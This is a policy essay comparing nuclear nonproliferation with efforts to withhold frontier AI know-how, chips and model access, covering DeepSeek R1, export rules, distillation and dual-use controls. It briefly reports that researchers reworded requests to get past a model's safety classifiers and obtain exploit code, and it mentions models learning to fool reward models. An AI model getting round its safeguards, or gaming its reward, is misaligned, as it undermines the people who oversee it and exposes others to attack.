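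Some training know-how is probably still tacit. Bomb designers, like AI developers, had a great deal of code, but said it did not replace judgment. The records of a successful training run show what the team did, but often not what it would have done if something had gone wrong.

Small experiments can also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much computing newer training methods save compared with an older type of network, the LSTM. In a tiny run of 10¹⁵ operations, all the improvements it tested cut the computing needed by a factor of only about eight. The savings were much larger at the scale of modern models. Withholding chips therefore also withholds some know-how, because a team without many chips can't easily tell which methods will matter in a big run and gets little practice at doing one.

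The same study finds that most of the improvement up to 2023 came from two changes. At that year's scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data accounted for most of the rest. Developers had published both ideas, so if the study is right, the most valuable know-how of that period was available to anyone who could understand the papers and afford the chips. Leading American developers have since become more secretive.

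### Who has it

Nobody publishes a count of the people who can train a frontier model. The five leading American laboratories and the ten Chinese companies in Nikkei's count give a rough minimum of fifteen firms. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the Chinese reasoning model of that name, lists 18 core contributors and more than 170 others. If each of the fifteen firms had a core group of that size, the total would be 270 people, and the largest laboratories surely have more. That total is several times the number of experienced American bomb designers, who all worked under government secrecy rules.

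AI researchers also change jobs freely. The DeepSeek list marks five contributors as having left the team. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, where both companies are based. Departing researchers are not allowed to take documents, but they can hardly avoid taking their skills with them. Foreign employers can recruit them too, as Huawei did with engineers from ASML.

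A government could restrict researchers from taking jobs abroad, but American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and some would leave, or never come, if accepting a job meant giving up the right to work elsewhere. The restriction would probably reduce how much know-how the country loses to its rivals, but it would also reduce how much the country learns from them, because researchers bring know-how with them when they change jobs.

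Inspectors can't help much, because they can count centrifuges and chips but can't examine what a person remembers. They might notice from public author lists and job announcements that a country has hired twenty experienced researchers, but those researchers could be working on medical software.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed the general method, which was to use reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to improve the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while solving a problem. Results improved with more training and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI published test scores and a few sample chains of thought, but not the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards. It showed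 users only a summary of each chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1. R1 solved 80% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for school students, at the first attempt. OpenAI reported 74% for o1. On a set of postgraduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77% and R1 scored 72%. Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little, but the models were about equally good.

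DeepSeek first built an experimental version called R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model it had already trained, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The program rewarded a correct answer and proper formatting. For each attempt, DeepSeek then calculated

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all 16. Suppose that four attempts are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely.

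DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, and R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model started writing longer solutions, checking its work and trying alternatives, although nobody had yet given it examples of doing so.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek edited several thousand of them into readable examples, trained the base model on these, and then added further rounds of training. Training on the examples at first cut the AIME score to 59%, but later rounds raised it to 79.8%. A rival that reads this learns to expect the drop and continue the run. Developers could once learn this kind of thing only from an engineer who already knew it.

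| What DeepSeek used | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Evidence that reinforcement learning on chains of thought works at large scale | OpenAI's announcement of o1 |
| The formula for comparing attempts | DeepSeek's own earlier paper of 2024, which simplified a method OpenAI researchers had published in 2017 |
| Rewards set by fixed rules | DeepSeek's own choice, by its account, because models learn to fool a reward that another model assigns |
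| The base model | DeepSeek's own training, on web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models |
| Readable worked examples | R1-Zero's solutions, edited by people and by another DeepSeek model |

The most useful thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI may have been the news that the approach worked. Fuchs's material and an official American history similarly gave the Soviet bomb team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. A company that wants to sell its product can't keep secret for long that its approach works.

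Any judgment of how independent the rest was relies partly on DeepSeek's word. The company acknowledges that the OpenAI-written answers on those web pages may have passed some ability to its model, but says it did not include them on purpose. Deliberate distillation would mean that it copied more than it admits. However, OpenAI had hidden o1's full chains of thought, which made them harder to copy, and DeepSeek describes R1-Zero's method in enough detail for other laboratories to test it.

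The 130 days are also a lead time for a company that was already close. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the run needed about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a sixth of GPT-4's total. A country with no such model would have needed much longer than 130 days in 2024. It would need less time now, because DeepSeek has published both the base model and the method.

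### How quickly methods improve

Researchers often measure better know-how by how much less computing a developer needs to reach the same level of ability, and call this algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing required halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction by a factor of about 3 each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the yearly factor at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50, and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, estimated 16 to 60.

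The differences are huge after a few years. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a run that once took C operations takes C / gᵗ after t years. The table applies this formula to GPT-4's 2×10²⁵ operations, run on 100 H100 chips that each perform 4×10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 7×10²³ | 7 months |
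| 6 times (Epoch AI) | 9×10²² | 27 days |
| 16 times (MIRI, lower figure) | 5×10²¹ | 34 hours |
| 60 times (MIRI, upper figure) | 9×10¹⁹ | 39 minutes |

The last row is not believable, since it would mean matching GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-2. A rate of 60 times a year might describe a short period, but it can't continue for three years from the same starting point. The MIRI researcher doesn't claim that it will, and in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) expects 20 times for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

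The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The MIRI figure also includes later phases, such as the reinforcement learning in R1, and covers only 2023 to 2025. It measures catching up, because it tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing so far. Developers who are catching up know what works, can learn from the leaders' outputs and can train for well-known tests. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given test score is reasonable, or maybe slightly high, but that it overstates progress in the methods themselves.

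Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that all such figures rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change an estimate nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, withholding would be more effective, because a well-chosen data set can take a great deal of work to assemble and companies seldom publish one, whereas an algorithm may be a page of mathematics that several teams could find independently.

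For withholding, the catch-up rate matters most, because a state refused the technology only has to reach a level that others have already reached. A rate of 3 to 20 times a year seems sensible to plan for. Even at 3 times a year, a stock of chips too small to train a given model today will be large enough within a few years if its owner can get the newer methods.

### Secret from birth, or free once published

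American law treats nuclear design information very differently from other technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing bomb material is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. The restriction applies as soon as someone has the idea, without any action by an official, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret".

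The government tested this power in 1979, when a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced it together without access to secrets. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the law is constitutional. MacKenzie writes that the case drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses. A student then found a report with detailed bomb-design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because someone had declassified it by mistake.

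Export rules, by contrast, do not apply to published information or to basic research intended for publication, so an American laboratory could free a secret training recipe from them by posting it online. Unpublished technical information needs a licence only if it relates to something on the control list, and in early December 2026 the list apparently had no entry for methods of training frontier models. The 2025 rule, now repealed, covered only their weights.

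If Congress or the Commerce Department added training methods, the rule on "deemed exports" would extend the control to offices inside the United States, because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as exporting it to that person's country. Chip companies already need licences for some of their engineers. At an AI laboratory, the rule could cut off a large part of the staff, as the order against Anthropic briefly did in June 2026. But it does not apply to permanent residents, who can also take secrets abroad.

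A law that made training methods secret from the moment they were devised would probably be hard to defend under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government could argue that some training methods are as dangerous as bomb designs, but it would have trouble showing this for a technique that also improves translation software.

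Contracts are a safer legal route. A company can require its staff to keep training recipes secret, and a government can make security clearances a condition of funding or access to its computers. Neither would stop DeepSeek from publishing, since it is outside American jurisdiction.

### A thousand files from Google

Trade-secret law can punish someone who takes a recipe, as it did Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes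 a document in which his company cited its experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip system and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that, when he copied the files, Ding knew or intended that Beijing would benefit, but the theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months.

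Ding is appealing. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the American government also imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected with him. Ding was sentenced more than three years after the last of those uploads. That is slow when the information may be out of date within a year or two, and punishment can't retrieve the files. A prison term of under a year may not deter an engineer who expects to run a company. A deemed-export rule would not have kept the files from Ding either, because he had become a permanent resident in 2021.

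### When models do some of the research

DeepSeek already used its models for part of the work on R1. One wrote programs to generate test cases for coding problems, and another rewrote R1-Zero's solutions and judged answers. If models also learn to design experiments, write training code and work out why a run failed, their weights will contain some of the skill that only teams have now. Anyone who stole the weights would then have a model that could help with the work, whereas Fuchs could only pass on a description of the bomb.

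A stolen model would give the thief general research skill, but it would reveal the developer's private training recipes only if they were in its training data. A developer that trains an internal version on its own code and experiment logs would get a better assistant, but the theft of that version would do much more damage. The thief would also need chips to run the experiments the model proposed, so hardware controls would still slow the thief down.

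Automation might make know-how easier to guard in one respect. If models did most of the work, a laboratory could manage with fewer people who understood the whole process, so competitors would have fewer of them to hire. But those people would also get less practice. Laboratories could then suffer the loss of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped would follow disarmament, and come to depend on weights and logs that someone else can copy.

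## Selling access to models and computing power while keeping the technology

A company can sell the use of its models without sharing their weights or training methods. AI companies do this by selling answers from hosted models, and they also rent out time on chips. Nuclear suppliers similarly sell reactor fuel while withholding enrichment technology, and most countries without enrichment plants accept this because they can buy the fuel. Unlike reactor fuel, however, a model's answers can help a customer reproduce the technology, and a hosted service can stop overnight.

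### Buying fuel instead of a plant

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines combine the refusal to sell plants with a promise of supply. Under paragraph 12, suppliers should help other states obtain nuclear material for peaceful use and encourage them to buy fuel services on the international market. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Urenco, France's Orano, China's CNNC and Russia's Rosatom, which has over 40% of the capacity. A power company usually provides its own uranium and pays one of them to enrich it.

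Even nuclear powers commonly depend on this market. The United States was getting roughly a quarter of its enriched uranium from Russia when it banned those imports in 2024, and it allowed exceptions until 2028 because American reactors could not immediately do without Russian uranium.

Fuel banks protect buyers whose supply is cut off for political reasons. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about one full load for a large reactor. A state with a clean inspection record can apply for it if a dispute stops its deliveries and it can't buy elsewhere. Russia and the United States keep their own reserves. No country is known to have drawn on the IAEA's bank, which is tiny compared with the needs of the world's more than 400 reactors. Having several competing sellers probably protects buyers more than fuel banks do.

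### Centrifuges in a sealed box

Some countries buy a whole enrichment plant on black-box terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks suppliers to deliver equipment "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". The supplier may still share what the buyer needs to license, install and run the plant safely. This clause covers methods that had already enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, including Urenco's centrifuges. Partners may develop a newer method together, but the same terms apply before they operate a prototype. The guidelines also encourage buyers to accept a plant with foreign partners instead of a purely national one.

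Urenco and Orano jointly own the company that builds the centrifuges for the plants at Eunice in New Mexico, which a Urenco subsidiary runs, and Tricastin in France, which Orano runs. The centrifuges arrive sealed and run for decades without maintenance, so an operator has no technical reason to open one. The operator learns how to run a plant, but not how to make a rotor that survives years at very high speed.

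Both host countries had nuclear weapons and enrichment experience long before they bought these machines, so the black-box arrangement has never been tested on a customer that badly needed to copy the technology.

### Two versions of one model

A hosted model is also a kind of black box, and the supplier decides who may use it and which requests it will answer. Anthropic used both powers in 2026. It offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, compares this with the government's later decision to readmit a limited list of organisations.

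On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it split the release because Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which makes it valuable to attackers as well as defenders.

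Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gains little of use. Similarly, under the suppliers' guidelines, an exported enrichment plant should, as far as practicable, be physically unable to enrich uranium above 20%. A classifier is easier to get round than a physical limit, because a user can keep rewording a request until one version works.

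### Why Fable 5 went offline

Three days later, Anthropic switched off both models because of the Commerce Department's order barring foreign users. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had worded requests in a way that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government said it feared that hostile actors might get past the safeguards too.

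Anthropic objected that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad bypass, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. When it ran the same tests on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is correct, the suspension kept almost nothing from attackers while depriving many other people of a useful tool.

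The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the 18-day order ended, with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts routine coding work more often. Anthropic also promised to let government testers examine its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

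That promise gives officials an early say in who may use a model, but it is voluntary. Anthropic wants regulation to include a "durable, transparent process" so defenders know what access they can count on. Nuclear customers already have something like this, because the suppliers publish the conditions a buyer must meet.

### What a rented chip gives away

Renting out computing power withholds less technology than selling access to a hosted model. The owner keeps the chips, but the customer can train a model on them and download the weights. A uranium enrichment company runs its own centrifuges and sets the level of enrichment. A data-centre owner is more like an enrichment company that lets the customer operate the plant and take home uranium of any grade. The data-centre owner knows how many chips the customer is using, but often not what for.

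For years American export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, took this position in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As controls on chip sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes much of this to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, though some of the chips were probably smuggled into China.

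### How American law now reaches rented computing

The BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 applies to the hardware, so BIS does not have to classify the rental itself as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China or another listed country.

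Most of the rule's details are meant to prevent evasion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as a unit. An operator that imported chips for permitted customers also needs a licence if it later switches to Chinese customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that American-owned data centres abroad are not exempt, and that a customer's failure to provide enough information counts as a sign of a violation. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if the exporter reports it.

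The rule can also apply to hosted models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule requires a licence when a permitted tenant uses the computing to train or supply models for a company from a listed country. A Singaporean company that rents chips and sells a model's answers to Chinese businesses might therefore be covered, depending on how much computing is involved.

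The limit is low by commercial standards but still leaves room for serious work. Training DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model beneath R1, took roughly 3.3×10²⁴ operations. On 760 H100s, at 4×10¹⁴ operations a second each, the same run would take

3.3×10²⁴ / (760 × 4×10¹⁴) ≈ 1.1×10⁷ seconds,

or about four months. A Chinese company could do that without crossing the limit.

BIS may not have had the power to make this rule. Its governing statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and BIS had supported a bill to add remote access. In December, Senator McCormick's office (2025) quoted a statement that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign users train models on such chips. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. National Law Review mocks the claim because BIS had never expressly told companies this.

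WilmerHale describes the older rule more narrowly, as covering chips in a data centre where one Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. Nvidia has since adopted a similar threshold. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the company will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than 50% of their chips to Chinese firms.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access and leave the choice of countries and chips to later regulations, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by early December. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow.

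Congress may act sooner through the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that negotiators have agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against Chinese AI firms using advanced chips abroad. A milder proposal from June would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

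### How answers teach another model

Distillation can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier chooses an ability, such as fixing software bugs, and writes thousands or millions of questions that require it. The copier then sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. If a program can check the answers, for example by running the code, the copier discards those that fail.

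It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers that remain. For an answer of T tokens, training reduces

L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T],

where each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. If the student gives a token a probability of 20%, that token contributes 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 60%, the contribution falls to 0.51. After enough varied examples, the student can often use the same approach on questions the teacher never answered.

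The teacher model can also score several answers generated by the student model. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, so the student learns from the teacher's scores without having to imitate its wording.

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, and Fortune (2026) reports disagreement about where copying ends and ordinary industry practice begins.

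### What Anthropic and OpenAI alleged

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with it. The table is based on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other models' answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
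| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools in long tasks |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the three companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed over 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. The 16 million exchanges come to fewer than 700 per account, so a single account could look like a busy programmer's. Anthropic says it spotted the copying from thousands of similar questions about one ability, sent at coordinated times and sometimes paid for by the same method. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

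The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. In September, American security agencies made a broader accusation against six companies based in China.

None of the three companies Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers and that other companies had seen the same users, but it published only totals and descriptions, not the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and supports controls on chip exports, so independent confirmation would help. Still, the accusation is specific, and two competing American companies made similar claims about DeepSeek.

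### How much a student learns

The best public measurement comes from DeepSeek's paper on R1. The company trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, mostly made with R1. That model then solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, the model solved only 47%.

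So the student model got fairly close to its teacher on this test, and far closer than it did by practising alone. The number of answers that Anthropic alleges is about sixteen times 800,000 for MiniMax and about four times for Moonshot, but less than a fifth of 800,000 for DeepSeek. If most of those answers were usable, a model could have learned a great deal from them.

Copying a private model is probably less effective than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, R1's student had access to R1's full written reasoning, which OpenAI, for one, has hidden from its customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek tried to get round this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, but such an account may read well without matching how the model originally reached the answer. Second, mathematics problems with checkable answers suit this kind of training, and a student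 may gain less on long or unfamiliar tasks.

The student model must also be capable already. DeepSeek's paper concludes that distillation is cheap and effective, but that advancing the frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A company can use distillation to stay close behind a leading developer, but it needs new answers each time the developer's models improve. MiniMax's quick switch to the newest Claude fits this pattern.

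Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. The copying step itself needs very little computing. Suppose that each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of usable text, and that the student used 37 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek's base model does. One pass through all of it would take

6 × (37×10⁹) × (13×10⁶ × 2,000) ≈ 6×10²¹ operations,

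or between five and six hours on 760 H100s. Training the base model takes four months on the same chips. Controls on chips therefore restrict a copier mainly by making it harder to build a strong student in the first place, and to run the reinforcement learning that may follow.

### Trying to keep the box closed

Urenco's customer receives a sealed machine and sells the enriched uranium, and neither reveals how to build a centrifuge. A model's answer, by contrast, can be both useful to a customer and a good training example. Anthropic is working on ways to make its answers less useful for training without making them worse for honest customers. But the more explanation an answer includes, the more a person or a student model can learn from it.

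The company can more easily limit how much anyone collects. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on the kinds of account that copiers used most, such as those for students and start-ups, and shares technical warning signs with other AI developers and cloud companies. Without this sharing, a banned customer can go to another seller. Stricter identity checks would slow copiers more but would also turn away some of the small foreign customers who are supposed to use hosted access instead of owning the technology.

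Some answers will still end up in other developers' training data because customers post them online, as happened when answers from OpenAI's models ended up in DeepSeek's training data. Hosted access therefore keeps the weights secret but gradually transfers some of the model's ability to other developers. It still protects the technology far better than publishing the weights would.

### The buyer's objections

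States without nuclear weapons have long disliked depending on suppliers for fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many feared that fuel banks would become an excuse to deny them enrichment. When the IAEA's board approved its fuel bank in 2010, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained. The bank does not require its users to give up enrichment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also accepts that its special terms for enrichment sales may not take away the rights of states that meet its conditions.

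Past cut-offs had made the fear of losing supply reasonable. The United States agreed in the 1960s to fuel India's Tarapur reactors, but stopped under a 1978 American law because India kept some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors. France took over the supply in 1982. Iran invested in the French enrichment company Eurodif in the 1970s and got no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

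An AI customer has less time to react to a cutoff than a reactor's owner. A reactor can run for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can store fuel in advance. Fable 5 stopped working for customers worldwide on the day of the American order, including those in allied countries that had done nothing wrong. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and the foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting on 30 June. Bove describes the possibility of the government turning off Anthropic's models again as a risk to the company's planned share sale, and it is also a risk to the company's foreign customers.

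The June suspension was mild because Anthropic's older models stayed available and customers could switch to a competitor. But the leading competitors are also American, so an order covering all of them would leave a foreign customer with much less choice than India had. China has no legal access to Claude to lose, because Anthropic does not sell there, and it has strong reasons to develop its own models.

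Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to a nuclear fuel reserve. A hospital or government that has downloaded one, and has the chips to run it, can keep using it whatever the US government decides. Open models are perhaps four months behind the best private ones. Many of the strongest come from China, so American cut-offs also make Chinese developers more attractive to customers.

France, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have all supported home-grown models. South Korea also wants to enrich its own uranium, for partly similar reasons. A national model protects a country against losing a hosted service, but training and running it usually takes American-designed chips, so the country still depends on the United States. If chip sales stopped, the government could keep using the chips and weights it already had, which would give it years to find another supplier, whereas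 Fable 5's customers had hours.

A former congressman warns in the Townhall article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that unreliable supply creates competitors. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under ITAR, the export rules that cover weapons. Foreign manufacturers then built a supply chain without American parts and advertised their satellites as "ITAR-free". His article opposes the chip bills now before Congress. Satellites, however, are easier to build without American help than frontier AI is. The warning applies better to hosted models, because a customer with an open-weight alternative can leave quickly.

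Suppliers could reassure buyers by promising to keep older models running during any dispute, or by publishing the grounds on which they would cut off a buyer's access. A counterpart to the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan would be harder to arrange. The IAEA can store reactor fuel there because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it much further. A bank of frontier models would have to store the weights outside the supplier's control, and anyone who copied them would have the complete model.

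## Whether dangerous uses of AI components can be separated from benign ones

AI components have no counterpart to reactor fuel, which works in a power station but not in a bomb. Chips that run a translation service can also train a model that writes cyberweapons, and a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. A supplier that wants to refuse only dangerous customers needs something it can check, preferably before it delivers the component. The main proposals are to check how much computing goes into a model, whether chips train models or only run them, and what a finished model can do.

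### Two properties that make control harder

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, and governments have managed to control many of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that the difficulty of controlling a technology depends on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly it could be converted from one use to the other. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, for example, but many military drones look like civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap each additional unit is.

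Each property can obstruct an arms control agreement. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also widespread, close inspection exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
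| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspections (production of bomb material) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 weapons technologies. Of the five in the dead zone, only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

"Dual Use Deception" classes nuclear technology as narrow in use, though its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Someone who inspects an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military objection. AI seems headed for what the paper calls the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology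 is also widely used. Whatever makes an AI system military is probably buried in its code, and a government that showed inspectors the code might reveal the workings of many other systems.

France reprocesses spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, and some civilian research reactors run on highly enriched uranium. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) is therefore wrong to say that reprocessing plutonium and enriching uranium to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, and the "hard lines between peaceful and military use" it describes are not so hard. An ordinary enrichment plant can also make either reactor fuel or bomb material. The paper is right that a country can run power reactors without enriching or reprocessing anything itself. The useful line is therefore between buying fuel and owning the plant, and an inspector who looks only at the plant won't find a line between peaceful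 and military use.

The dead zone applies less certainly to AI components than to AI weapons. Vaynman and Volpe excluded the means of production and parts such as microprocessors from their data, so they have no cases like AI chips or lithography machines. They also studied agreements between states, whereas a supplier can refuse a sale without inspecting anyone and needs inspections only if it attaches conditions to a sale.

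Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so American intelligence could distinguish them, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles without on-site inspections. Satellites became harder to classify, because spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Engineers might be able to make AI uses easier to tell apart, as happened with missiles, by building data centres that can run models but visibly can't train them.

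### Counting the operations in a training run

Most legal lines so far are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls this the first compute threshold in operation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A rule now in force under the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer.

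These numbers stand in for ability. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that limiting ability directly would be preferable, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, which may be too late. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the estimate. The number of operations also roughly tracks the cost of the run and the model's ability.

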